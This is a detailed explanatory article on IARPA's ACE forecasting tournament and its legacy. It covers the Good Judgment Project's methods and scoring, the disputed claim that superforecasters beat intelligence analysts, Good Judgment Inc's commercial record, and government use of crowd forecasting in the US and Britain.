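# The Legacy of IARPA's ACE Forecasting Program: Superforecasting, Good Judgment Inc and Good Judgment Open

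## The US intelligence forecasting tournament, 2011 to 2015

Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) was a program of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the agency that funds research for the US intelligence services. From 2011 to 2015 it ran a forecasting tournament in which thousands of volunteers estimated the probability of world events, such as a president losing office or the oil price passing a given level. The Good Judgment Project, a team led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers at the University of Pennsylvania, won the tournament and called its best volunteers "superforecasters". The win later led to a book, a company and a public forecasting website, and some governments and online communities began using forecasts scored for accuracy. Much of what people now say about superforecasters is based on this one tournament's results.

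### What IARPA wanted and how the contest ran

Intelligence analysts express most of their forecasts in words, which readers can easily misunderstand. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, the US joint chiefs of staff put the chance of success at roughly 30% and told President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance". Kennedy apparently took that to mean better odds. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) retell the episode in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* to argue for numerical forecasts. Numbers also make it possible to check a forecaster's accuracy afterwards, which a National Academy of Sciences report had pressed the agencies to start doing. IARPA's web page for the program, *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE)*, gives the goal as more accurate, precise and timely forecasts, through better ways to collect, weight and combine many analysts' judgments.

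IARPA funded five competing research teams. Each recruited its own forecasters and chose its own methods, but all five answered the same questions, which the intelligence community selected. According to *The Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program*, a US government case study, the teams sent in forecasts every day and an independent evaluator scored them. The benchmark was a control group, whose forecasts the evaluator combined into an unweighted average. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019), a review that draws heavily on Tetlock's later book, reports that the teams' targets were to beat the control group by 20% in the first year and by 50% in the fourth.

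The tournament had about 100 questions a year at first and more than 500 over its four years. In the first two years, questions stayed open for an average of 102 days. The Good Judgment Project began with 2,246 participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, mostly American and 83% male. It paid them $150 for the first season and $250 for the second, however well they did. Popular Science's *How a US intelligence program created a team of 'Superforecasters'* reports that by the end of the first season the team had already reached the accuracy IARPA required for the last. IARPA dropped the other four teams after the second season, so teams competed against each other in only two of the four years.

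### Scoring a probability

The Brier score is the squared gap between a forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event a 70% chance scores 0.09 if it happens (0.3 squared) and 0.49 if it doesn't (0.7 squared). ACE used the original version of the score, which adds up the squared gaps for every possible answer, "no" as well as "yes". On a two-answer question this doubles the score, so the same forecast scores 0.18 or 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 2, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.5. The project's Brier scores below all use the 0-to-2 scale. Percentage comparisons are the same on both scales, because "40% more accurate" means a Brier score 40% lower.

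The rule rewards honesty because, on the 0-to-1 scale, someone who believes the chance is p but reports q can expect a score of p(1 − p) + (q − p)², which is lowest when q equals p. It also penalizes confident mistakes heavily. One early question asked whether a clash involving government forces would kill a civilian in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. The project's best forecasters started near 20%, about the historical rate, and lowered their forecasts as the weeks passed. On December 11 a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. On the 0-to-2 scale, the trained teams averaged 1.44 on that question, worse than the 1.31 averaged by untrained volunteers working alone.

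A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and events given 20% happen about 20% of the time. Somebody who gave every question the historical average would be well calibrated but not useful. The Brier score also reflects resolution, the ability to separate events that will happen from events that won't. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) found that the volunteers were fairly well calibrated, but less so when they were certain. Forecasts of 100% made in the first fifth of the time a question was open were right only about 70% of the time. The superforecasters were better calibrated than the rest, but much of their lead came from resolution.

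### The project's four methods

The team randomly assigned volunteers in the tournament to different kinds of training and different ways of working, so the evidence on training and teamwork is unusually good for this field.

Training took about 45 minutes and taught forecasters to start from how often similar events had happened, to average several estimates where they had them, and to watch for overconfidence and other common errors. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, put the gain in accuracy at about 10%, and the project's later paper on all four years, as Kokotajlo quotes it, gives 6 to 11%. The effect is modest, but it's surprising that less than an hour of training improved forecasts for months.

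Teamwork was a more open bet. Forecasters who work alone make independent errors, which tend to cancel in an average, and groups can talk themselves into a shared mistake. The teams won anyway. Members shared articles and argued over each other's reasons, and the ones who commented more were more accurate. Tetlock and colleagues put the gain over working alone at roughly 10%, while Tetlock's book says 23%. Some of that spread may come down to timing. These are the average scores from the second season, for questions open at least a month:

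| Second-season group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecaster teams | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Among trained forecasters, the teams' advantage was about 5% in the first week and a third in the last. The raw averages are only a rough guide because volunteers chose which questions to answer, but teams still performed better in the paper's statistical tests, which adjusted for this.

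The third method put the best forecasters together. In the middle weeks, these superforecasters' score was about half that of untrained people working alone and a third lower than that of ordinary trained teams (bottom row of the table).

The last method was a statistical algorithm that gave more weight to people with good records and to recent forecasts, then extremized the result, pushing the combined probability away from 50%. A simple version of extremizing turns an average p into p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a). With a = 2, an average of 70% becomes 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 84%.

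The project extremized the average because each forecaster had only part of the available information. If two people start at 50% and each sees a different, independent piece of evidence strong enough to move them to 70%, their average is 70%. Someone who had seen both pieces would be at 84%, which is what the formula gives. If both had read the same newspaper story, 70% would have been right and the adjustment would only add overconfidence. In the worked example, extremizing improves the score only if events with an average forecast of 70% happen more than about 77% of the time. The project estimated the exponent from data instead of fixing it at 2.

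Tetlock and colleagues credit the algorithm with a 35% improvement over plain averaging, the largest of the effects they list. An expert whom Kokotajlo interviewed thought later data suggested that extremizing had succeeded in the tournament by luck, because the method should usually produce small gains and occasionally a large loss. However, Mellers and colleagues report that the full algorithm beat the alternatives in all four years.

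### Picking the superforecasters, and whether they stayed good

After the first season, the project took the five best performers from each of its twelve experimental conditions and put these 60 people in five teams of twelve. It called them the top 2%, though 60 is nearer 3% of those who started. Because each condition supplied five people, they weren't strictly the 60 best scorers overall. The project repeated the selection every year.

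Advisers had disagreed about the plan. If the top scores were mostly luck, the chosen 60 should have fallen back toward the average in the second season. Mellers and colleagues found no sign of this in the 2014 paper, and a 2015 follow-up, *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, reports the same for two years in a row. Mellers, Stone and colleagues, in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), followed 743 forecasters from the wider pool over 199 events and found their accuracy "surprisingly consistent over time". According to the book, about 70% of superforecasters kept that status from one year to the next, and the correlation between forecasters' accuracy in consecutive years was 0.65.

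A correlation of 0.65 is high for this kind of measure, but taken at face value it implies that a top group should fall back about a third of the way toward the average if nothing else changes. The superforecasters didn't, so something else probably helped them. They had gained a flattering title and excellent teammates, and they worked far harder, making 7.8 forecasts per question against 1.6 in regular teams. Assignment to the elite teams wasn't random, so the experiment can't separate the effects of talent from those of treatment. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge this when they ask how superforecasters would have done without the label and how ordinary forecasters would have done with it.

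### How big was the win?

Three figures circulate for the margin of victory. They measure different things.

Steven Rieber, IARPA's program manager, gave the figure of "more than 50%" for the Good Judgment Project's margin over the control group. *The Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program* gives "more than 70%" for the same comparison. The two figures are compatible because the margin grew, from 60% in the first year to 78% in the second, according to the book. The control group was easy to beat, since its forecast was a plain average from people with no training and no teammates.

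The "35% to 72%" range compares the simple median of the superforecasters' forecasts, with no algorithm applied, against each of the rival research teams. Good Judgment Inc, the later company, published it on a page preserved as Longterm Wiki's *The First Championship Season*. This is arguably the most impressive of the three comparisons, because the rival teams were also trying to beat the crowd. Tetlock and colleagues give 40% for the project's best algorithms against the other teams.

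### The claim about analysts with secret information

None of these margins involves professional intelligence analysts, but the best-known claim about superforecasters is that they were 30% more accurate than analysts who could read classified material.

The claim that the Good Judgment Project's best forecasters beat intelligence analysts goes back to a *Washington Post* column by David Ignatius, published on November 1, 2013. Citing a participant in the project, Ignatius wrote that these forecasters had done "about 30 percent better" than the average analyst with access to intercepted communications and other secrets. Radio and press reports repeated the claim. Later writers, including the project's own researchers in a 2017 paper, cited in its support a study by Seth Goldstein of IARPA and colleagues, which circulated in 2015 but never appeared in a journal.

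*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, by technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and the research consultancy Arb (2022), is the fullest examination of that study (the first two names are forum usernames). Goldstein's team compared the project with the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, an internal exchange on a classified network where only US government analysts could trade. In a prediction market, people buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price works as a probability. On 139 questions from 2013 and 2014, the analysts' market had an average Brier score of 0.23 and the project's best method scored 0.15, making that method 34.7% more accurate.

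The number is real, but it compares the winning method, "All Surveys Logit", with the analysts' market price, not superforecasters with analysts. The method combined forecasts from regular forecasters and superforecasters, weighted them by the forecasters' past accuracy and other traits, and extremized the result. The analysts' market price had no such processing. Goldstein's team also picked the winner after seeing the results of many methods, although they replied that several others came within 2% of it.

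All of the gap could come from the aggregation. In the same study, the project's own prediction market did about as well as the analysts' market, and a plain average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse, so the volunteers' ranking against the analysts depended on how their forecasts were combined. Tetlock, quoted by Kokotajlo, said the project beat the analysts' market by "25 or 30 percent". Superforecasters beat the project's own market by about the same margin, which also suggests that the two markets were roughly level.

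The Arb review infers that the analysts would have closed much of the gap if their forecasts had been run through the same algorithm. That is plausible, but nobody has published a test of it. Other possible explanations include thin trading on the classified exchange and a tendency to overrate information because it is secret. Christian Ruhl, commenting on the review, adds that analysts may have been trading well outside their specialties, in which case the market's results are weak evidence of how well experts forecast in their own fields. The market may also not represent the agencies' normal work. Mandel (2019), in *Too Soon to Tell If the US Intelligence Community Prediction Market Is More Accurate Than Intelligence Reports*, disputes the evidence that the market improved on ordinary written analysis.

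In response, Good Judgment Inc executives Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler concede that no data exist on whether any individual superforecaster beat any individual analyst, and that the company's website had used imprecise language. They also point out that Ignatius can't have been reporting Goldstein's full results, because fewer than a fifth of the 139 questions had closed when his column ran. He may have seen figures from the year before, but they don't know.

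Their positive case relies on the following season, when the project did give superforecasters their own market. That market did about as well as All Surveys Logit on the same questions, with no statistically significant difference. All Surveys Logit had beaten the analysts' market by 34.7% a year earlier, so perhaps a superforecaster market would have too. This argument is better than it first looks because it compares two markets rather than a market and an algorithm. But it combines results from two years and two sets of questions, and the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the two methods were equally accurate. It also compares a small group picked for accuracy with analysts who weren't picked that way.

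The study supports the conclusion that volunteers who read public sources and traded in an ordinary prediction market were roughly as accurate as analysts with access to classified information. Drawing further conclusions would require the analysts' individual forecasts. IARPA (2017) released millions of the volunteers' forecasts for anyone to study, but much of the information about the analysts' market remains classified.

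## The book, the company and the public website, from 2015

Tetlock described the tournament in *Superforecasting: The Art and Science of Prediction* (2015), written with the journalist Dan Gardner. It became a *New York Times* bestseller and made the word "superforecaster" widely known. It was more optimistic than his *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), for which he had spent about twenty years scoring forecasts by 284 professional political observers. The observers did badly, and those who thought they were doing well tended to do worse. Krueger's 2022 profile in the University of Pennsylvania's alumni magazine cites a columnist's 2010 headline that readers would be better off "picking numbers out of a hat" than listening to a pundit.

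### The argument of *Superforecasting*

Tetlock and Gardner argue that some people can forecast world events better than others, though only up to a point, and that scoring numerical forecasts shows who they are. They attribute the skill largely to habits of thought that "can be learned and cultivated by any intelligent, thoughtful, determined person" (quoted in Krueger).

One habit is breaking a question into parts, which they call "Fermi-izing" after the physicist Enrico Fermi. Forecasters in the tournament had to predict whether scientists would find unusually high levels of polonium in the remains of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat. The superforecaster Bill Flack first asked whether polonium would still be detectable so many years after the death, and then how it could have got there. Arafat's Palestinian rivals might have poisoned him, for example, or somebody might have contaminated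 the body later. A forecaster who gave in to the temptation to ask only whether Israel poisoned Arafat could miss these possibilities.

Tetlock and Gardner also advise starting from the base rate, meaning how often similar events have happened, before considering what is special about the case. The forecasters who opened the South China Sea question near 20% were doing this. After that, forecasters should update often, usually by small amounts. Bayes' rule gives the size of each update. The forecaster multiplies the current odds by how many times likelier the news is if the event is coming than if it isn't. Someone at 20% (odds of 1 to 4) who reads a report that is one and a half times as likely if the event is coming as if it isn't should move to odds of 1.5 to 4, or about 27%. Few superforecasters do this arithmetic explicitly, but Tetlock and Gardner think their forecasts move roughly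 this way. Finally, they recommend working in teams whose members question each other's reasons.

The evidence for these habits is uneven. The project's experiments support training and teamwork, but the training taught several habits at once, and much of the book's description of good forecasters comes from observing people who had already done well. Kokotajlo ranks fifteen factors by a rough mix of importance and strength of evidence. Past performance in the same broad domain comes first, followed by making more predictions on the same question and spending longer on them. Domain expertise is sixth, which fits poorly with the popular idea that amateurs win because they aren't experts. The outside view, Fermi-izing and Bayesian reasoning are twelfth to fourteenth, and practice is last. Readers are most likely to take these low-ranked habits from the book, though a low rank may reflect thin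 evidence rather than a small effect.

Krueger also reports that commitment to self-improvement was the strongest predictor of performance. Some of this correlation may arise because people who see themselves near the top of a leaderboard have more reason to keep working.

Nassim Taleb, who wrote *The Black Swan*, has a more basic objection. He argues that rare, extreme events drive history and that nobody can put useful probabilities on them, so skill at ordinary questions matters little. The tournament's results can't refute him, because its questions generally concerned events between a month and a year away. Tetlock and Gardner reply that even extreme events take time to have their effects. Perhaps nobody could have forecast the attacks of September 11, 2001, but forecasters could have tackled the questions that followed, such as whether the United States would threaten the Taliban with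 military action. They also concede that there is no evidence that anyone can forecast more than the obvious about geopolitics ten years ahead.

The reply defends forecasting after a shock well, but it doesn't help much with preparing for one. A government deciding how many masks to stockpile needs a probability for the pandemic itself. Checking whether anyone is good at such forecasts is also hard, partly because old long-range predictions are vague. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy cites a 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use sometime between 1972 and 1988, which nobody can score without deciding what counts as reliable.

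### Good Judgment Inc

Tetlock and Mellers co-founded Good Judgment Inc to sell the project's methods. Good Judgment's *Our Team* also lists David Wayrynen as a co-founder and Warren Hatch as chief executive. Krueger dates the founding to 2015, while the *gj llc* entry in village.do, a business directory, gives 2014. The company was certainly operating by November 10, 2015, when Tetlock (2015) used its letterhead for *Revolutionizing the Assessment of Alpha-Pundits*, a proposal to test famous pundits against superforecasters. It may have been registered earlier, but 2015 is the better-supported date.

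The company's main product is access to a network of nearly 200 paid superforecasters. According to Good Judgment's *Who are the Superforecasters?*, a client works with the company's staff to turn a worry into a question with a clear answer. The superforecasters then discuss the question on a private platform, give probabilities within days and revise them as news comes in. An algorithm combines their forecasts every day, and the client sees the current and past results on an online dashboard called FutureFirst. Clients can also buy written summaries of the superforecasters' reasoning.

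The company also sells training, ranging from two-hour lectures to workshops that take the equivalent of a full day. Organizations that want to run their own tournaments can buy private copies of its forecasting platform. A reporter for Entrepreneur spent two days at one workshop, trying to shed cognitive biases and making forecasts with the other participants. The tournament's training results are encouraging for this business, but they come from volunteers who spent months forecasting after their training. Employees who return to other work after a workshop may benefit less.

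Banks, government agencies and sports teams have bought forecasts, and Krueger says the finance industry is particularly interested. Before the 2020 US election, for example, clients wanted to know how likely the corporate tax rate was to rise if Joe Biden won. Questions like this suit the method because the client already has a decision that depends on the answer.

The company's best-known public success was a forecast of Covid-19 deaths. On March 17, 2020, when the United States had reported fewer than 100 deaths, the superforecasters were already estimating for a nonprofit organization how many people would die worldwide by March 31, 2021. Their median was roughly 2.5 million, about 11% below the eventual count of 2,818,245. Terry Murray, a senior adviser to the company, told Krueger that most other forecasters were looking no more than a month ahead and that she could find no public forecasts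 to compare with the superforecasters'.

This estimate was impressive, and it was useful when officials were still unsure whether they faced something like an ordinary flu season. But the median doesn't show how certain the forecasters were. A group that thought anything from 100,000 to 50 million deaths was plausible could have had the same median as a group that was nearly sure of 2 to 3 million, yet only the narrower forecast would have been much help to a hospital planner. The estimate also doesn't establish that superforecasters beat epidemiologists, because there is nothing to compare it with.

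Krueger reports that Goldman Sachs bought travel and tourism stocks after reading the superforecasters' later forecasts of when a vaccine would be widely available. The European Central Bank cited their growing confidence during the summer of 2020 that a vaccine would arrive by early 2021.

The company has had prominent misses as well. In early 2022 its superforecasters put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine below 50%. They later wrote in a review that decisions largely controlled by one person are harder to forecast than group decisions. That's plausible, but they proposed the explanation after the miss, so it needs testing on new questions. A forecast below 50% isn't necessarily a mistake when the event happens, just as one close estimate of Covid deaths doesn't prove skill. Judging the company takes a long series of similar questions, which is why its record on interest rates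 matters.

### How Good Judgment Open works

Good Judgment Open is the company's free public website and its main source of recruits. The company counts more than 100,000 users, though many people who join sites like this answer a few questions and leave.

The site groups questions by theme into "challenges", often with a sponsor. Sponsors have included *The Economist*, Sky News and the newsletter Nonrival. A typical question from 2022 was whether a law raising the US federal minimum wage from $7.25 an hour would pass before March 1, 2023. In late July 2022, the crowd gave it a 10% chance. Users enter a probability for each possible answer and can give their reasons, which others can read and dispute. They can change their forecast at any time. Until they do, the site carries it forward and scores it for each day.

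The site reports an ordinary Brier score, on the 0-to-2 scale, and an "accuracy score" relative to the crowd. The accuracy score is needed because users choose their own questions, and someone who picks only easy ones will have a low Brier score without much skill. Schuler, Murmann and Beisemann (2020), in *A Note on Improving the Measurement of the Quality of Forecasts*, set out the formula:

accuracy score = (your average daily Brier score − the average of the crowd's median daily scores on the same days) × (days you had a forecast ÷ days the question was open)

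Negative scores are better than the crowd and positive ones worse. Suppose a yes-or-no question stays open for 100 days and the event happens. The median user's score is 0.32 every day, which is what a forecast of 60% earns. These are the results for four users who each make one forecast and leave it alone:

| Forecast | First day | Daily Brier score | Gap to the median | Accuracy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
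| 80% | Day 1 | 0.08 | −0.24 | −0.24 |
| 80% | Day 41 | 0.08 | −0.24 | −0.14 |
| 40% | Day 1 | 0.72 | +0.40 | +0.40 |
| 40% | Day 41 | 0.72 | +0.40 | +0.24 |

The score rewards people for being right early. Schuler and colleagues object to the last two rows, where the user who said 40% on day 1 gets a worse score than the one who said it on day 41. They consider the early mistake more forgivable because that user had less information. Their alternative gives later errors more weight and treats every day without a forecast as the worst possible score of 2. This would suit a business that wants early warnings, but it would push people to guess at questions they know nothing about.

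Once someone has decided to answer a question, they still do best on average by entering the probability they believe. A single user can barely move the median, so subtracting it doesn't change which forecast minimizes that user's expected score. Competing for first place changes the incentives. If ten unrelated events each have an 80% chance, someone who enters 100% for all of them has about an 11% chance of a perfect result, which would put them ahead of everyone who entered 80%. Short leaderboards therefore tend to have lucky, overconfident people at the top.

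Scoring users against the crowd also lets them benefit from other people's errors. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) describes an extreme case in which a user enters bad forecasts from many fake accounts to make her real account look better. A more ordinary concern is that users will withhold their best evidence, even though sharing evidence was part of why the tournament's teams did well.

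The company guards against some of this when it recruits. A commenter quotes its selection rules under *Will I (@Bayesian) be a superforecaster before 2027?*, a question on a play-money prediction market. Candidates must have forecast on at least 100 Good Judgment Open questions, over any number of years. Each autumn the staff look for users who consistently beat the crowd, giving most weight to the average accuracy score per closed question. They also read candidates' comments, because clients pay for the reasoning, and consider how well candidates get on with others, because superforecasters work in teams. People who pass go through a three-month probation before they can use the title, which is now a registered trademark.

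The word "superforecaster" no longer means quite what it did in the tournament, where the project chose people by their scores. Today's superforecasters also have to write well, cooperate and want the job. Many equally accurate people presumably never apply. In an early discussion on Good Judgment Open, one of the original superforecasters reported searching about 18,000 users for the very best records over at least 20 questions. Only 21 qualified, and several were newcomers who had overtaken original superforecasters, including the one who ran the search. Luck can matter a lot over 20 questions, but the search does suggest that an open website can find talented forecasters the tournament missed.

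### The record on interest rates

Central banks announce their rate decisions on dates fixed long in advance, and the outcome is never in dispute. Futures prices also provide a strong benchmark, because traders bet large sums on these decisions. If futures prices imply that the Federal Reserve's rate will fall by an average of 0.19 percentage points, and the only realistic outcomes are no change and a cut of 0.25 points, the implied chance of a cut is about 75%.

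The conversion fails when traders see more than two possible outcomes, as Diercks, Katz and Wright (2026) point out in *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets*. Big institutions also use interest-rate markets as insurance, which can push prices away from what anyone expects. Some of a forecaster's lead over futures may therefore come from flaws in the benchmark.

The best independent evidence comes from the *Financial Times*, whose data journalist Joel Suss has repeatedly scored the superforecasters against futures. According to the summary in Good Judgment's *Alternative data*, the superforecasters were 30% more accurate on average in 2024-2025. Suss wrote that their lead was "looking less fluky as time goes on". In a later update, quoted in Good Judgment's *Monetary Policy Radar*, he found them ahead in 2025, as in 2023 and 2024. Good Judgment supplies the forecasts, but the newspaper that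 scored them has no stake in the outcome. The main weakness is the small sample. The Federal Reserve has eight scheduled meetings a year, so even three years give only 24 decisions, and one or two surprises can account for much of the difference.

The company itself makes larger claims. In *Superforecasting the Fed* (2025), published days before the Federal Reserve's December meeting, Good Judgment said it expected to finish the year about twice as accurate as both the futures and Polymarket, a large prediction market, if the Fed cut rates, which the Fed did.

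Karvetski, the company's senior data scientist, wrote *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim* in response to a boast by Polymarket's chief executive. For 25 meetings of the US, European, British and Japanese central banks, he scored the probabilities that the superforecasters and Polymarket gave to a rate rise, hold or cut on every day when both had a forecast. Lower scores are better. Over all 1,756 daily comparisons, the superforecasters averaged 0.135, which was 15% lower than Polymarket's 0.159. They were ahead on 76% of days.

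That average gives more weight to meetings with more days of forecasts. When Karvetski counted each meeting equally, the scores were 0.102 and 0.126, a gap of 19%. Both methods favor the same side, but forecasts for one meeting barely change from day to day, so 1,756 days provide far less evidence than 1,756 separate questions would. The effective sample size is closer to 25, and Karvetski reports no test of whether chance could explain the gap. He limits his claim to central banks, and a lead there might not carry over to elections or wars.

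Kalshi, a rival that opened in 2021, is a federally regulated US prediction market with an apparently perfect record on Federal Reserve decisions. Diercks and colleagues, one of whom works at the Federal Reserve Board, found that the outcome Kalshi's traders thought most likely on the day before each Federal Reserve meeting since 2022 was the one that happened. *Kalshi maintains a 'perfect forecast record' in predicting Fed rate decisions* (Angelo, 2026) brought the result to a wide audience in January 2026.

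Kalshi's advantage over futures in this test comes from a single meeting. In September 2024 traders were split between cuts of 0.25 and 0.50 points, and Kalshi's prices favored the larger cut, which was correct. The most likely outcome can be right even when traders aren't very confident in it. If they had put 60% on the larger cut and 40% on the smaller, their most likely outcome would have had an error of zero. Their average expectation would have been a cut of 0.40 points, an error of 0.10, and their Brier score would have been 0.32. When Diercks and colleagues used Kalshi's average expectation, which is the kind of number futures give, its typical error on the eve of meetings was 0.01 points, no better than that of futures.

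A test on the eve of a meeting is also much easier than one that averages over weeks. By then officials have given their speeches and the economic data are out, so most forecasters agree. Before the January 2026 meeting, Kalshi's traders put the chance of no change at 99%. In *Makers or Takers*, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) studied more than 300,000 Kalshi contracts of all kinds and found that prices become more accurate as a market nears its close.

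Suppose two forecasters follow a Federal Reserve meeting for 70 days, about the average in Karvetski's data, and the Fed then cuts rates. One gives the cut a 70% chance for the first 60 days and the other gives it 50%. Both move to 99% for the last ten. On the day before the decision, both have a nearly perfect Brier score of 0.0002. Averaged over the 70 days, their scores are 0.15 and 0.43. The averaged scores matter more to an investor who has to take a position two months ahead, and they are the scores on which the superforecasters have done well.

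Kalshi looks less exceptional about 150 days before a meeting, when its errors were very similar to those of the professional forecasters whom the Federal Reserve Bank of New York surveys. Diercks and colleagues didn't compare Kalshi with superforecasters, and neither did Karvetski, who left Kalshi out. Finding out which forecasts better would take daily probabilities from both for the same meetings.

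## Use by governments, 2015 to 2026

IARPA paid for the ACE tournament to improve intelligence analysis, but the Good Judgment Project's win did little to improve it. The US agencies' own prediction market closed in 2020, and crowd forecasts rarely appeared in the reports that officials read. Britain started later and gave its forecasting platform a clear owner, but little public evidence shows how much its forecasts affect decisions.

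### The classified market

The Intelligence Community Prediction Market, the analysts' exchange in the disputed 30% comparison, opened in 2010. Its traders used points instead of money to avoid conflicts of interest. The market also risked a political backlash. In 2003, according to Lawfare, two senators denounced a planned Pentagon market in political events as a "federal betting parlor on atrocities and terrorism", and the Pentagon promptly dropped the plan.

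The classified prediction market attracted about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people, according to *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022). The paper cites evidence that the market was more accurate than ordinary intelligence reports, though Mandel disputes this. One official interviewed for the paper estimated that only 10 to 20 finished reports ever cited the market.

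The market never had a permanent owner. The National Intelligence Council, which writes the agencies' joint assessments, took it on and then handed it back to IARPA. IARPA's leaders decided that running a finished system was outside their job of researching new ones. The market's funding ran out in 2020.

The agencies made only slightly more use of the Good Judgment Project's methods. They gave analysts its training module, one of the project's smaller improvements, but did not adopt the largest, its aggregation algorithm. None of the people Samotin and colleagues interviewed knew of any attempt to include forecasts from polls like the project's in finished reports.

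### Pairing crowds with machines

IARPA continued to fund research through its Hybrid Forecasting Competition, which tested whether statistical models could make a crowd more accurate. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2023) reports the results for SAGE, one of the competing systems, from April to November 2019.

SAGE's 547 forecasters came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and earned $20 for each weekly session of at least five forecasts. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three versions of the site. The first showed historical data, the second added a model's forecast, and the third also let people adjust the model. IARPA's evaluators ran a separate control group of 538 people, who saw neither charts nor models. Both groups worked on the same 398 questions, such as the price of gasoline in Nairobi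 that November. Most of the models were simple projections of past figures, and forecasters could see a model's forecast on only 177 of the questions.

SAGE's best official method scored 0.3065 on the 0-to-2 scale. The best method using the control group scored 0.3398, so SAGE was about 10% more accurate. Benjamin and colleagues then estimated where the gap came from by adding SAGE's features one at a time:

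| Feature added to the control group's forecasts | Total gain in Brier score | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| SAGE's way of combining human forecasts | 0.010 | 31% |
| Forecasts from SAGE's own participants | 0.032 | 97% |
| Forecasts made by the models | 0.033 | 100% |

The second step, adding SAGE's participants, accounts for most of the gain. Many of them had seen model forecasts, but adding them also doubled the crowd to 1,085 people, which might have helped on its own. People with access to models did slightly worse on average than the control group, and only the most skilled did better. The order of the steps also matters, because a model can improve the forecast less once a thousand people have answered. Models may be more useful on questions that few people want to forecast.

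Good Judgment Inc claims that 100 superforecasters beat the competition's hybrid systems, which drew on more than 1,000 people. The claim is compatible with SAGE's win, since SAGE only had to beat online workers whom nobody had selected for accuracy. It also fits the ACE results, in which selecting the best people made a large difference. But the company benefits from the claim, and the comparison is better evidence about the effect of selection than about whether machines help. A fairer test would have given the superforecasters the models as well.

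Alongside the competition, IARPA ran the Geopolitical Forecasting Challenge on HeroX, a prize-contest website, where outsiders competed to build forecasting methods. Intelligence Community News' *IARPA announces Geopolitical Forecasting Challenge 2 winners* (2020) reported the end of the second round in March 2020, the same year the classified market lost its funding.

### Foretell, INFER and RAND

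A public forecasting platform outlasted the classified one. The public platform began as Foretell at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank, and became INFER at a University of Maryland laboratory that works on intelligence and security. In 2024 it moved to RAND, a policy research institute, and became the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Members of the public forecast on it alongside analysts and subject experts.

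*RAND's 2024 Forecasting Impact Overview*, from the RAND Forecasting Initiative, counts 32,565 forecasts on 124 questions that year. A group of 50 "pro" forecasters, chosen for their past performance, consistently beat the wider crowd. This result, from a platform that Good Judgment doesn't run, supports the tournament's finding that good forecasters tend to stay good. But the pros also had assigned topics and meetings with experts, so talent may not explain all of their lead.

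RAND researchers used the platform to collect forecasts for studies of Russian disinformation in Germany and of China's ability to make advanced chipmaking machines. A US government client wanted forecasts about places where conflict might break out, including the South China Sea. According to the overview, these forecasts informed research or raised awareness among decision-makers, but it lists no government decision that they changed.

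### Cosmic Bazaar

The British government's internal forecasting platform, Cosmic Bazaar, opened in April 2020. The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021) describes civil servants, diplomats, police officers and spies logging on to forecast whether China would invade Taiwan by a given date, or how far Covid rates would fall.

The Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment runs it. The official and a supporting team are part of the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which writes most of the assessments that senior officials review before ministers see them. INFER (2023) put the number of forecasters at 2,000, from 41 government departments and several allied countries. The number of British officials must therefore be somewhat lower, and the total doesn't show how many people forecast regularly.

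Cosmic Bazaar appears to have no public accuracy scores, so outsiders can't tell whether it is more accurate than a simple base rate, let alone the written assessments it is supposed to improve. In 2023, INFER and Cosmic Bazaar agreed to ask their separate crowds identical questions about science and technology, which gave them a chance to produce scores. In their announcement, they promised to look for trends, disagreements and early warnings, but they didn't mention publishing scores.

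Other British efforts offer little more evidence that departments changed how they work. The Behavioural Insights Team, a policy research group that began inside the British government, ran an earlier tournament that included civil servants. The top five performers included an HR coordinator from the team's own staff and an anonymous senior civil servant. Good Judgment Inc has also worked with the British firm ForgeFront, but a supplier's partnership is weak evidence of change within departments.

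### Why US agencies didn't adopt the methods

The best evidence on what hinders government use comes from 25 national security professionals whom Samotin and colleagues interviewed in 2021 and 2022. The researchers sorted the answers under five possible obstacles, and an answer could count toward more than one. The most common was bureaucratic politics (60% of interviewees), followed by decision-makers' lack of interest (56%) and doubts or ignorance about the methods' accuracy (48%). Only 8% cited difficulty of use, and 8% a lack of transparency.

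Career incentives are the clearest part of the bureaucratic problem. Scoring a forecast exposes errors that vague wording would hide, and one interviewee thought mid-level officials would be "very apprehensive" about this. A prediction market also gives junior analysts' views the same standing as senior analysts', which people who built their careers on expertise don't welcome. Analysts lost nothing by ignoring the market, and one who did so said he had taken its users for bored people "who did not have an actual job".

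Secrecy makes this worse. A classified platform excludes most potential forecasters, and its results are hard to circulate. An unclassified platform may reveal what the government is worried about. Of the 18 interviewees with a view on which kind to use, nine wanted only an unclassified platform, six wanted both and three wanted only a classified one.

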